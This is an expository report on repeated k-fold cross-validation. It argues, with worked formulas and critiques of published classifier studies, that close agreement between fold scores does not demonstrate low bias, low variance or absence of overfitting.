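# Repeated k-fold cross-validation as evidence of low bias, low variance and no overfitting

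## What are repeated k-fold cross-validation, bias, variance and overfitting?

Repeated k-fold cross-validation is a procedure for estimating how accurately a classifier will label new cases, using only the data already available. A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to a class, such as "malignant" for a tumour sample or "spam" for an e-mail. A learning algorithm builds this rule from a training set of cases whose classes are already known. The term "learning algorithm" here includes any rescaling of the measurements, selection of variables and tuning of settings. Each run of the algorithm on a training set produces one fitted classifier.

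Testing a classifier on its own training cases usually overstates its performance, because the algorithm has already fitted it to those cases. Berrar (2024) notes in *Cross-validation* that the ideal test would use a fresh sample from the same population, but researchers often cannot get one. Cross-validation is the standard substitute. It trains a classifier on part of the dataset, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out until every case has been used for testing.

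In many applied papers, researchers also plot the results fold by fold, see that they lie close together, and conclude that the classifier has low bias, low variance and no overfitting. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what these terms mean, and in this setting "bias" and "variance" each have two meanings.

### The procedure

In this report, n is the number of cases in the dataset, k is the number of folds, m is the number of cases in a fold and R is the number of repeats.

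1. Shuffle the n cases into random order.
2. Cut the shuffled list into k folds of m = n/k cases each.
3. Set the first fold aside and run the whole learning algorithm, from scratch, on the other k − 1 folds.
4. Apply the resulting fitted classifier to the m cases set aside, and record the share it labels correctly.
5. Do the same for the second fold, the third, and so on up to the k-th. This completes one repeat.
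6. Go back to step 1 with a new shuffle, until there are R repeats.
7. Average all the recorded shares.

If a(r, j) is the accuracy on fold j in repeat r, the averaged score is

Â = (1 / Rk) × Σ a(r, j), summed over r = 1, …, R and j = 1, …, k.

When k does not divide n evenly, the folds differ slightly in size. Weighting each fold's accuracy by its size makes every case count equally and gives the same result as calculating accuracy from all the predictions pooled together. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that the fold average and the pooled figure can differ for measures that are not plain averages over cases, so a paper should state which one it reports.

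With n = 100, k = 5 and R = 10, each fold holds 20 cases and each training set holds 80. One repeat produces five fitted classifiers, so ten repeats produce 50. In an invented example, the five classifiers in the first repeat label 18, 17, 19, 16 and 18 of their 20 test cases correctly. The fold accuracies are 0.90, 0.85, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.88. A second shuffle might give a mean of 0.86 and a third 0.89, and Â is the mean of the ten repeat means. With 20 cases in a fold, one more mistake lowers that fold's accuracy by five percentage points.

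In the same run, each case is in exactly one test fold per repeat, so it receives ten out-of-fold predictions, each from a different fitted classifier. It is also in the training set of the other 40 classifiers. The ten predictions may differ. For example, a borderline case may be classified correctly in seven repeats and incorrectly in three, purely because of which other cases shared its fold. This dependence on the shuffle is split noise, and the procedure is repeated to average it out. *Predicting Working Memory in Healthy Older Adults*, a machine-learning study that used the procedure, calls it "internal variance". *Estimating misclassification error*, a simulation study of cross-validation methods, describes 10 to 30 repeats as the accepted practice.

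After computing the score, the researcher normally runs the learning algorithm once more on all 100 cases, and this 51st classifier is used in the clinic or phone app. No cases remain to test it on. Berrar describes each fold's model as only an estimate of this final model, and the averaged score as an estimate of the final model's performance. Using the score this way assumes that a classifier trained on 100 cases will behave much like classifiers trained on 80 of them.

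### Stratified folds, leave-one-out and hold-out

Stratified cross-validation assigns cases to folds at random while keeping the class proportions in each fold close to those of the whole dataset. Berrar gives the example of 80 positive and 20 negative cases in ten folds, where stratification puts about eight positives and two negatives in each. Without stratification, each fold has about a 9.5 per cent chance of containing no negatives, so on average nearly one fold per repeat will have none. Accuracy on such a fold does not measure how well the classifier handles negatives.

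Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k equal to n, so each fold is a single case and each training set has n − 1 cases. Only one such split exists, so reshuffling the data gives the same folds and repetition has no split noise to remove.

In a single hold-out split, the researcher sets aside one random part of the data, often between a tenth and a third, then trains once on the remainder and tests once, without rotating the test set as k-fold cross-validation does. This takes little computation and can be adequate with a large dataset. The review *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) advises against it for small datasets, where both the training set and the test set would have too few cases.

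The common use of ten stratified folds owes much to Kohavi (1995), *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*. Kohavi tested cross-validation and the bootstrap, which draws its training sets from the data with replacement. He used two learning algorithms, one that builds decision trees and one that combines simple probabilities, on six real datasets and a seventh with random labels. The experiment involved more than half a million training runs. He drew 50 training samples from each dataset, ran the estimation methods inside each sample, and compared the estimates with the accuracy measured on cases outside that sample.

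With two or five folds, cross-validation tended to give estimates that were too low, because each classifier trained on noticeably fewer cases than the full sample contained. Most estimates were reasonably good at ten folds and almost unbiased at 20. Stratification slightly reduced both bias and variance. Bootstrap estimates varied less but were badly off on some datasets. On one of these, the estimate for decision trees was off by 9.8 percentage points.

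He recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for model selection, meaning choosing one classifier from several, on real datasets similar to those he had used. People later took the recommendation to be broader than that. Baygin and colleagues caution against turning it into a universal rule that ignores sample size, related cases and the stability of the learning algorithm.

### Bias, variance and overfitting of a learning algorithm

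Imagine drawing many datasets of the same size from one population and running the same learning algorithm on each. For any new case there would be a whole collection of predictions, one from each fitted classifier. The bias of the learning algorithm is the error of the typical prediction in that collection. Its variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. (For squared error, a standard formula adds the squared bias, the variance and unavoidable noise to give the expected error.)

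Suppose a café owner uses a month of records to make a rule for telling busy days from quiet ones, and the rule is "every day is quiet". The rule has high bias because it is wrong every Saturday, when the café is busy. It has no variance because the owner would have made the same rule from another month's records. This is called underfitting, which means the rule is too simple to capture the pattern in the data.

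Suppose instead that the owner keeps adding exceptions until the rule reproduces all of last month without an error. One exception makes the 14th a busy day, because a coach party happened to stop for lunch on that date, but no coach comes the next month. The owner has overfitted the rule, which now includes accidental features of last month's records and predicts new days less well as a result. This way of making a rule also has high variance, because another month's records would have produced a different set of exceptions.

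Curve fitting shows the same contrast more precisely. Berrar notes that a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all n points on a graph if their horizontal positions are distinct. Its error on those points is zero, but it has fitted the random noise in the measurements along with the real relation. A straight line is less affected by the noise but may miss the bend in the relation, and neither is likely to predict the next point well.

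Overfitting and high variance often occur together, but overfitting is a result of training an algorithm on a particular dataset, while variance is how much the algorithm's predictions would vary across many possible training datasets. The researcher usually has only one of those datasets.

### Bias and variance of the estimate

The averaged score Â is itself a measurement, and statisticians describe any measurement by its bias and variance. Let A be the true accuracy that the score is meant to estimate, and let E stand for the average over new datasets and new random splits. Then

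bias of the estimate = E[Â] − A

variance of the estimate = E[(Â − E[Â])²].

The bias of a cross-validated score is how far it lies from the true accuracy on average. Its variance is how much it would change with a new dataset and new splits. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) use the terms this way when they describe the cross-validation estimate of prediction error as nearly unbiased but potentially highly variable. Their description concerns the estimation procedure, so it applies to good and bad classifiers alike.

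The bias and variance of an accuracy estimate can differ from those of the learning algorithm. For example, if a disease affects 30 per cent of a population, an algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the rule "healthy" has a true accuracy of 70 per cent. It has no variance, but it is highly biased and wrong about every sick person. Cross-validating it on 10,000 people gives an estimate near 70 per cent, with no bias and a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point from one dataset to the next. With 20 people, the standard deviation rises to about ten points, although the algorithm is the same.

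Kohavi was writing about the bias and variance of accuracy estimates, so bias here means an error in the measurement. To assess the final accuracy of a classifier, he wrote, one would like "an estimation method with low bias and low variance". He added that absolute accuracies matter less when choosing between classifiers. If the method underestimates all the candidates by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same, so it is worth accepting some bias to get a lower variance.

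The phrase "low bias and low variance" has since come to be applied to classifiers rather than to the methods used to estimate their accuracy. In *A real-time phenotyping framework using machine learning for plant stress severity rating*, Naik, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built classifiers that grade iron deficiency in soybean plants on a five-point scale, from the percentages of yellow and brown in a photograph of the leaves. They had 4,366 usable photographs and ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times. They explain this choice by writing that a classifier's absolute accuracy is less important for generalization because "it could be subject to bias and overfitting". Almost immediately afterwards, they cite Kohavi as saying that the ideal estimation method would have low bias and low variance.

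The second statement reports Kohavi correctly. The first repeats his remark about absolute accuracies but changes the reason. It says the accuracy matters less because something may be wrong with the classifier, whereas Kohavi's reason was that the measurement error is common to all the candidates. Together, the two sentences suggest that an estimation method with low bias and low variance protects the classifier from bias and overfitting, which it does not. The slip changes what a reader takes the cross-validation to have shown, but not the scores that Naik and colleagues computed. They also tested their classifier on plants of different genetic material and on a later year's field experiment.

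An earlier paper on gene selection, *The identification of informative genes from multiple datasets with increasing complexity*, states outright that k-fold cross-validation "leads to a better classification with lower bias and variance" than other ways of training and testing on a single dataset. Taken literally, this cannot be right for a fixed learning algorithm, because cross-validation scores the classifiers the algorithm produces but does not change the algorithm. A researcher can use the scores to choose a better algorithm or setting, but then the improvement comes from that choice, and the performance of the chosen algorithm or setting needs a separate estimate, usually from nested cross-validation.

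### What authors plot for each fold

Papers that argue from the agreement of folds usually display one of three things.

The simplest is accuracy by fold, shown as a list, a line or a box plot. *SMMF*, a study that grades bladder cancer from MRI scans, lists ten fold accuracies between 0.9204 and 0.9602, reports their variance as 0.0001, and infers "better stability and generalization". The spread looks smaller than it is because variance is in squared units. The ten accuracies have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, and the best is about four points above the worst. *A novel multistage ensemble approach for prediction and classification of diabetes* presents a box plot of accuracies from three repeats of ten-fold cross-validation as a demonstration of consistency.

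Most classifiers give each case a score and call it positive if the score exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the positives but also wrongly flags more negatives. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this tradeoff, with the share of positives caught on the vertical axis and the share of negatives wrongly flagged on the horizontal. The area under the curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

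In *MultiV_Nm*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025) predict where cells chemically modify their RNA, and they draw one such curve per fold. They take the very small fluctuation between the curves as proof that the model is robust and generalizes well. They also run five-fold cross-validation ten times and report a mean AUC of 0.9389 with a standard deviation of 0.0045.

Training curves by epoch appear mainly in work on neural networks, which are trained in many passes over the data, called epochs. The curves show accuracy or error after each epoch, with one line for the training cases and one for the held-out fold. Hossain, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning techniques for microscopic fungi classification*, plot the average of five folds with a shaded band for the standard deviation. Training accuracy ends near 99 per cent and held-out accuracy near 95, and they read the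 narrow bands as "proving the model is stable". Training curves are the only one of the three displays that includes performance on the training cases, because these papers compute fold accuracies and ROC curves from out-of-fold predictions alone.

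## What does it show when the results of all folds agree?

Goyal, Khanna and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to recognize multiple sclerosis from the blood levels of eight cytokines, which are signalling proteins of the immune system (*Computational Intelligence Technique for Prediction of Multiple Sclerosis Based on Serum Cytokines*, 2019). A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, did best. They ran six-fold cross-validation three times to show that it was "not overfitted, underfitted or biased", reasoning that if the accuracy varies little, the model is robust and its predictions are reliable.

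Many researchers treat agreement between folds as evidence that a model is stable or generalizes. *Risk modeling for esophageal cancer based on adaptive Lasso and Cox regression* takes a small standard deviation over ten folds as a sign that the model "performs stably on different datasets", although the folds are ten parts of one dataset. *Do nutritional variables improve cardiovascular disease prediction?* reports standard deviations of the AUC between about 0.006 and 0.025 over five folds, and infers that the chosen settings generalized consistently. The review *Navigating the microarray landscape* gives the general advice that a smaller standard deviation indicates more stable performance.

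Some papers draw broader conclusions from agreement between folds. Bai and colleagues conclude from their near-identical fold curves that their classifier of RNA sites keeps its accuracy "under different data distributions". Hossain and colleagues conclude that their network "generalizes effectively to new fungi classes", though every fold contained the same five classes.

A small spread in scores across folds is evidence that a classifier is good only if a worse classifier would have produced a larger spread. So it helps to know how much the scores would vary by chance alone.

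### The spread to expect from fold size

When one repeat ends, each of the n cases has one out-of-fold prediction, which is either right or wrong. Let p be the share that are right. Suppose for the moment that each case's result would have been the same whichever fold it had landed in. Then the shuffle simply deals out n fixed results, like cards, into k hands of m. For dealing without replacement, the variance of one fold's accuracy is

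Var(a) = [p(1 − p) / m] × (n − m) / (n − 1).

The last factor is close to (k − 1)/k. It is below 1 because the folds share a fixed stock of right answers, so a fold that gets more than its share leaves fewer for the others. The usual standard deviation of k numbers divides the sum of squared deviations by k − 1 instead of k, and this cancels the factor almost exactly. That leaves a simple rule:

expected standard deviation of the fold accuracies ≈ √(p(1 − p) / m).

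Some software divides by k instead of k − 1, which makes the standard deviation about 11 per cent smaller with five folds and 5 per cent smaller with ten. In the invented example of five folds of 20 cases with a mean accuracy of 0.88, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 20) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. The five accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

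The rule depends only on p and m, so the learning algorithm, the number of variables and the quality of the data affect the spread only through p. Making the folds four times as large halves the spread. High accuracy also reduces it. At the same fold size, a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time has little more than half the spread of one that is right 80 per cent of the time. Results from stratified folds vary slightly less than the rule predicts, because each fold contains the same mix of classes. Similar reasoning applies to the AUC, but the formula is longer because it depends on the numbers of positives and negatives in each fold.

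The comparison is rough, because a standard deviation calculated from a handful of numbers is uncertain. With five folds, it will usually fall between 0.35 and 1.7 times the expected value by chance alone. With ten folds, the range is about 0.55 to 1.45.

### Checking the rule on published results

Hossain and colleagues divided 9,114 images of fungi into five folds of about 1,823. The fold accuracies run from 94.35 to 95.94 per cent. They report a standard deviation of 0.0055, calculated with divisor k; using k − 1 gives 0.0061. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,823) = 0.0051, and would produce a spread at least as wide as theirs in about one run in five. A spread this narrow is therefore expected on folds of this size from any classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time.

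*DeFungi* (Pineda Sopo, Hajati and Gheisari, 2021), the paper that introduced the same image collection, had tested several neural networks on 2,500 of the images, in ten folds of 250. The best network, VGG16, averaged 85.04 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The newer network's spread is less than a third as large, but that doesn't show it is steadier, because the rule predicts an even bigger drop, from 2.3 points to 0.5, from the larger folds and higher accuracy alone.

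In the bladder cancer study *SMMF*, the ten fold accuracies are all multiples of 1/176, ranging from 162/176 to 169/176, so each fold held 176 images. Their standard deviation, with divisor k − 1, is 1.3 percentage points, while the rule gives 1.8. The folds agree slightly more closely than expected, but a spread this small would occur by chance in about one run in ten.

Bai and colleagues ran both five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation, ten times each, which allows a check on the effect of fold size. If they used all 10,690 training sites, each fold held 2,138 sites in the five-fold runs and 1,069 in the ten-fold runs. The rule then gives 0.74 and 1.04 points, and they report 0.72 and 1.16. They do not state whether they calculated the reported figures from single folds or from the averages of whole repeats, but the values fit single folds. In the ten-fold runs, each classifier had more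 training data and average accuracy was slightly higher, but the results look less stable because each test fold was half the size.

| Data and number of folds | Mean accuracy (%) | Cases per fold | Expected SD (points) | Observed SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus images, 5 folds | 95.1 | 1,823 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| RNA sites, 5 folds | 86.4 | 2,138 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| RNA sites, 10 folds | 86.8 | 1,069 | 1.04 | 1.16 |
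| Bladder scans, 10 folds | 93.8 | 176 | 1.82 | 1.26 |
| Fungus images (VGG16), 10 folds | 85.0 | 250 | 2.26 | 1.96 |

### Why a flaw in the data leaves the folds in agreement

Random splitting is meant to make the folds alike, so a flaw that runs through the whole dataset affects every fold about equally. It shifts every fold's accuracy by about the same amount, so the accuracies can agree even when they are all too high or too low.

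The multiple sclerosis study shows how large such a flaw can be. Its main dataset had 1,109 records, but only 168 came from people whose blood the researchers had measured, all of them in Russia. Goyal and colleagues generated the other 85 per cent from the means and standard deviations in two earlier American papers, assuming that cytokine levels follow a normal distribution. Means and standard deviations don't show how the eight cytokine levels vary together in one person. For most of the dataset, the random forest was therefore learning to tell apart normal distributions that the researchers had simulated. All the folds contained these artificial records, so their results could agree perfectly without showing whether real American patients have similar patterns of cytokine levels.

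Agreement between folds also does not reveal mistakes in the reported figures. Goyal and colleagues report that the random forest had an accuracy of 90.9 per cent, but also that it correctly classified 75.6 per cent of one class and 85.7 per cent of the other. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of these two rates and cannot be higher than both, so the three figures cannot describe the same set of predictions.

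The fungus study has a problem with its class names. Pineda Sopo and colleagues had sorted the photographs by the shapes of the fungal threads and spores, and they describe each class only as "compatible with" a broad group, either moulds or the skin fungi called dermatophytes. They also warn that a final diagnosis from this kind of direct view is almost impossible. Hossain and colleagues give the five classes species names, including *Candida albicans*, a yeast, although none of the original classes is a yeast. Renaming a class does not change which images belong to it, so every fold accuracy stays the same. A classifier could sort the shapes correctly 95 per cent of the time and still give a doctor the wrong species.

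The images in that dataset are also related to one another, because they are square patches cut from about 600 photographs, roughly 15 from each. Hossain and colleagues describe dividing the dataset into five equal folds, but do not mention keeping patches from the same photograph together. If they assigned patches to folds at random, patches from the same photograph were in both the training set and the test fold, which is a form of leakage.

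The spread between folds gives no warning of this. The rule for the expected spread assumes only that the shuffle deals out single cases at random, so it holds however similar some of those cases are. If the researcher keeps each photograph whole, the spread grows. With c patches per photograph, and a correlation of ρ between the results for two patches from the same photograph, the variance of a fold's accuracy is larger by a factor of about

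1 + (c − 1)ρ.

With 15 patches and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.8, which would nearly double the expected spread in the fungus study from 0.5 to 1.0 points.

The possible effect is larger in the bladder cancer study. The researchers produced its 1,760 images by flipping, shearing and brightening 316 slices of scans from 138 patients. They say only that they divided the data into ten subsets for the ten-fold run. A fold made of whole patients would contain about 14 people. In the extreme case where the classifier gets either all or none of a patient's images right, the expected standard deviation would be about 6.5 points instead of 1.8. The close agreement between folds of 176 images is therefore weak evidence about how the classifier performs from one patient to another.

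Random folds can also hide real differences within a dataset. The RNA sites come in four chemical types. When Bai and colleagues trained on only one type, they got better results on that type than on the other three. Their random folds could not have shown this, because each contained all four types in similar proportions. Close agreement between those folds is therefore no evidence that the classifier would perform well on a different distribution.

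### What agreement between folds does support

Agreement between folds helps to rule out a lucky split. Hossain and colleagues' headline accuracy of 95.39 per cent comes from a single split, with 80 per cent of the data used for training and 20 per cent for testing. Taken alone, that result could come from the best of many possible splits. But the five folds average 95.05 per cent, only about half a standard deviation below the headline figure, so the figure does not depend on an unusually easy test set, though it may have other faults.

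Agreement is also evidence that training works reliably. A neural network starts from random numbers, and a training run occasionally goes badly. If the true accuracies of the fitted classifiers vary from fold to fold with a standard deviation of τ, the variance between fold results becomes roughly

p(1 − p) / m + τ².

Suppose τ is two percentage points. In folds of 1,823 cases at 95 per cent accuracy, the expected spread rises from 0.5 to 2.1 points, which is easy to see. In folds of 20 cases at 88 per cent accuracy, it rises only from 7.3 to 7.5 points, which is too little to notice. Close agreement in large folds, as in the fungus study, is therefore reasonable evidence that the fitted classifiers are about equally accurate.

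Rare failures are harder to exclude. If one training run in twenty failed at random, all five runs in a single repeat of five-fold cross-validation would still succeed 77 per cent of the time. All 50 runs in ten repeats would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time, so repetition helps here. (The averages of whole repeats lie closer together than single folds, because each average covers every case in the dataset.)

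### When the folds disagree

A spread well above the expected value is often more informative than a small one. Pineda Sopo and colleagues also tested the Inception V3 network, starting from a version already trained on ordinary photographs. It averaged 82.8 per cent across the ten folds, with a range of 76.4 to 88.4 and a standard deviation of 3.7 points, against an expected 2.4. Chance alone would produce a spread this wide in only about one run in a hundred, though this was the most extreme result among the six networks they tested this way.

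Pineda Sopo and colleagues list each fold's accuracy and its loss, a measure of error that also penalizes confident mistakes. The two most accurate folds had losses of about 0.40, while the other eight had losses between 0.64 and 0.95. Those two folds may have been more accurate simply because their training runs reached a better solution. The researchers stopped training automatically after eight steps in a row without improvement, so some runs may have ended too early.

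The same network trained from scratch had a spread of only 1.8 points across folds, below the expected 2.8, but its average accuracy was 73.3 per cent. That was more than nine points lower than the accuracy of the other version, whose folds were less consistent.

When several classifiers are tested on the same folds, fold size can't explain why the results of some vary more than others. *AI-driven vibration-based event classification in railway switches and crossings* compared ten classifiers this way, keeping all the data from one event in the same fold. The three best had an average accuracy of about 80 per cent, with standard deviations of 2.1 to 2.4 points. Two neural networks averaged 79 and 78 per cent, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 4.0 points. Accuracies this similar should have almost the same spread, so the networks may well be less stable to train. But with only five folds,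 chance could also explain a difference of this size.

Unstable training is one of several possible causes of a wide spread between folds. If related cases are kept in the same fold, the spread can widen because one fold may receive a whole group that is hard to classify. An outlier in a test fold can add at most one error to the accuracy calculation, but it can dominate the fold's average loss. An outlier in a training set can distort the fitted classifier.

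To find out why one fold gives a poor result, a researcher can keep the folds the same and retrain with new random starting values. If the result improves, the training was unstable. If it stays poor, the researcher can check whether cases in that fold share a hospital, a camera or a batch of wrong labels.

### More cautious readings

Some recent papers draw a weaker conclusion when the folds agree. *Early vs late fusion of qMIDS with machine learning based classifiers*, a study of oral cancer diagnosis from gene activity, found that the AUC varied little over ten folds. The researchers called this "supportive rather than definitive evidence against overfitting" and wrote that independent groups of patients were still needed.

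For *CogD-ML*, Barua, Rahman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 352 people in Bangladesh, mostly students, and tried to predict from twelve answers whether a person was likely to buy products through social media. They tested eight classifiers with stratified five-fold cross-validation, so each fold held about 70 people. The best average accuracy was 87.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points across folds. By the simple binomial rule, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, or about 3.1 after allowing for stratification, so the observed spread is not unusual.

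Barua and colleagues noticed that the six leading classifiers differed less from one another than each did from fold to fold. They concluded that their design could pick out a weak classifier, a single decision tree, but could not rank the best ones. They also showed how much a single training run can mislead. When they trained one small neural network with eleven random starting values, its accuracy on the same 71 test cases ranged from 79 to 93 per cent.

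They did include a "stability ranking", which scores each classifier by the inverse of its standard deviation. Logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted answers, came first with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. But a rule that always predicts "likely to buy" would rank higher. About 82 per cent of the respondents were in that class, and stratification puts almost the same share in every fold, so the rule would score about 82 per cent each time, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

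The spread between folds is also a poor basis for an error bar. Barua and colleagues calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals by dividing each standard deviation by the square root of five, which gave 86.5 to 88.5 per cent for logistic regression. Even a fixed classifier tested on 352 independent people would have an interval of about 3.5 points on either side, more than three times as wide. Part of the problem is that the folds are not fully independent, as Barua and colleagues warned. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no formula can estimate the variance of a k-fold score without bias for every possible distribution of data. They wrote in an earlier version of the paper that simple estimates may be far too low.

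Barua and colleagues also tried their classifiers on a survey of 253 people in North India about environmentally friendly products, which used a different questionnaire. The accuracy of one of the leading classifiers rose from 87 to 93 per cent, but only because 92 per cent of the new respondents were likely buyers. Its AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.775, and it correctly classified just three of the 20 unlikely buyers.

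## Can cross-validation show that a classifier has low bias and low variance?

A cross-validated accuracy of 80 per cent means an error of 20 per cent, which may come from bias, variance or noise. Bias is error that the learning algorithm makes on the same cases whatever data it trains on. Variance is error that falls on different cases with each new training set, and noise is error that no algorithm could avoid. The average accuracy and the spread between folds don't show how much of the error comes from each source. Repeated cross-validation gives some information about variance if the researcher keeps every out-of-fold prediction, but it tends to underestimate the variance because the training sets overlap heavily.

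### Dividing the error into noise, bias and variance

The division is simplest when an algorithm predicts a number and squared error measures its mistakes. Consider all cases that share one particular set of measurements. Let t be the true outcome of such a case and t̄ the average outcome. Let y be the prediction after training on one dataset, and ȳ the average prediction over all training sets of the same size. Then

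E[(t − y)²] = E[(t − t̄)²] + (t̄ − ȳ)² + E[(y − ȳ)²].

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance, in that order. Suppose that patients with certain test results stay in hospital for 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of one day. If an algorithm's predictions for them average 12 days, with a standard deviation of 3 days across training sets, the expected squared error is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. An algorithm whose predictions average 13 days, with a standard deviation of 2 days, has the same expected squared error.

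Classification needs other definitions, because a predicted label is simply right or wrong. The usual measure is 0–1 loss, which counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate. Kohavi and Wolpert, in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996), proposed a version in which the terms still add up. For one case, let P(c) be the share of training sets that lead the algorithm to predict class c, and let Q(c) be the probability that the true class is c. Then

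noise = ½ (1 − Σ Q(c)²)

squared bias = ½ Σ (Q(c) − P(c))²

variance = ½ (1 − Σ P(c)²),

with each sum running over the classes. Σ P(c)² is the probability that classifiers from two independent training sets give the case the same label. The variance is therefore half the probability that they disagree, which makes it easy to interpret.

*A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss* (Domingos, 2000) defines bias and variance in the same way for both kinds of loss. Under 0–1 loss, the typical prediction for a case is the label that the algorithm gives most often across training sets. The bias is 0 if the typical prediction is the best possible one and 1 if it isn't. The variance is the share of training sets that lead to a different prediction.

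In a longer version, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos objects that Kohavi and Wolpert's formulas assign some bias even to the best possible classifier. If a random 10 per cent of people with certain measurements are ill, no rule based on those measurements can do better than calling them all healthy. The resulting 10 per cent error is unavoidable, but the formulas count nine percentage points of it as noise and one as bias. The two schemes can therefore give different figures for the same algorithm, so a paper that reports a figure for "low bias" has to state which scheme it used.

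### Why variance can reduce classification errors

In regression, variance always adds to the expected squared error, but in classification it can reduce the error. Suppose there are two classes and no noise. Where the typical prediction is right, any departure from it is a mistake, so the error equals the variance. Where the typical prediction is wrong, any departure from it is correct, so the error is 1 minus the variance.

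If the algorithm mislabels a patient after training on seven out of every ten training sets, its typical prediction for that patient is wrong, its variance is 0.3 and its error is 0.7. An algorithm that always gave this typical prediction would have no variance but would mislabel the patient every time.

With noise, the two-class formula that Domingos derives for one case is

expected error = (2p − 1) × noise + bias ± variance,

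where p is the share of training sets that lead to the best possible prediction. The sign is plus where the typical prediction is the best one and minus where it isn't. For example, if p is 0.8 and the noise is 0.1, the expected error is 0.06 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.26. Counting directly gives the same result, because the best label is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the other label 90 per cent, and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

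With more than two classes, variance helps less on badly predicted cases, because a changed prediction may be another wrong label.

The subtraction is large enough to matter on real data. Domingos took 30 public datasets, set aside a third of each for testing, and drew 100 bootstrap training sets from the rest. He assumed no noise. As he let decision trees grow deeper, their variance rose on 26 of the 30 datasets, but variance on cases where the typical prediction was wrong usually offset much of the error that variance added elsewhere. The textbook pattern, with the lowest error at an intermediate depth, appeared on only ten datasets. On 14, trees with no depth limit did best, and on six the best tree had a single split. A researcher therefore can't infer bias and variance from the error by assuming that a simple classifier must have high bias or that the best classifier balances the two.

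### Two algorithms with the same accuracy

Suppose a researcher runs ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases with no label noise, so each fold holds 100 cases. Algorithm A gets the same 200 cases wrong whatever it trains on. Whether Algorithm B gets a case wrong depends on the training set. The probability is 0.2 for every case, and errors on different cases are independent.

Both algorithms have an expected accuracy of 80 per cent. In Domingos's terms, A's error is all bias and B's is all variance. (Kohavi and Wolpert's formulas agree about A but split B's error into 0.04 of squared bias and 0.16 of variance.)

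The spread between folds is also the same. A's accuracy on a fold depends on how many of the 200 hard cases are in it, while B's depends on how many of the fold's 100 cases it happens to misclassify. By the binomial rule in the previous section, the expected standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04 for each. A box plot of the ten folds would not show which algorithm produced it.

The difference between A and B matters because their errors have different remedies. If the researcher trains B on eleven independent training sets and takes a majority vote, the vote is right on 98.8 per cent of cases, because B's mistakes fall on different cases each time. The same vote among eleven versions of A is still right on 80 per cent. More data may also help B more than A. Webb's *Bias and variance* summarizes experiments by Webb and Damien Brain in which variance fell as training sets grew, while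 bias showed no clear trend. Reducing A's error would probably take a different algorithm, or measurements that distinguish the hard cases.

B also shows that a cross-validated accuracy can be trustworthy even when individual predictions aren't. In *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) distinguish two kinds of stability. An algorithm has hypothesis stability if adding a few cases to its training set rarely changes its prediction for a new case. It has loss stability if adding them hardly changes its true error rate. B has perfect loss stability, since every classifier it produces is right 80 per cent of the time, but two of those classifiers disagree on about a third of cases. Nachum and colleagues argue that the accuracy of a cross-validated score depends more on loss stability than on how similar the classifiers are. A good cross-validation estimate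 therefore doesn't require stable predictions, and can't be evidence of them.

B is artificial, but the majority algorithm, one of the simplest algorithms, behaves similarly. Nachum and colleagues use it as a benchmark. It ignores all measurements and predicts whichever class is more common in its training set. If the two classes are equally common in the population, two training sets can lead to opposite predictions for every case, and both classifiers will still be right half the time.

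### Why the classifiers from different folds look alike

A natural reply is that the ten classifiers in one repeat come from different training sets, so that agreement among them should reveal low variance after all. But the training sets are not very different. In ten-fold cross-validation each contains nine folds, and any two have eight of those nine in common, so they share 89 per cent of their cases. For k folds the shared fraction is

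(k − 2) / (k − 1),

which is 75 per cent for five folds. Only two-fold cross-validation gives separate training sets, each with half the data.

The effect is easy to calculate for an algorithm that predicts the average outcome of its training cases. When two training sets of m cases share a fraction s of them, the shared cases cancel out of the difference between the two averages. If the outcomes have variance σ², the variance of that difference is

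2σ²(1 − s) / m,

compared with 2σ²/m for training sets with no cases in common. With s = 8/9, the variance observed among the ten predictions is on average one ninth of the algorithm's real variance at that training size. With five folds it is a quarter. Classifiers don't behave as smoothly as averages, so these factors won't carry over exactly to a decision tree or a neural network, but shared training cases push the result in the same direction.

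A single repeat also gives only one out-of-fold prediction per person, so the researcher never sees two classifiers tested on the same person.

### What repetition adds if the predictions are kept

Most papers report only an average score for the out-of-fold predictions from all R repeats. If the researcher stores the predictions in a table with one row per case and one column per repeat, the table shows how often the algorithm's prediction for each case changes between repeats.

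A convenient summary is pairwise agreement, which is the chance that two different repeats give a case the same label. If a case is wrong in w of R repeats and there are two classes, its agreement is

[w(w − 1) + (R − w)(R − w − 1)] / [R(R − 1)].

A borderline case that is classified correctly in seven of ten repeats and incorrectly in three has an agreement of (6 + 42) / 90, or 53 per cent. The algorithm's agreement is the average over all cases.

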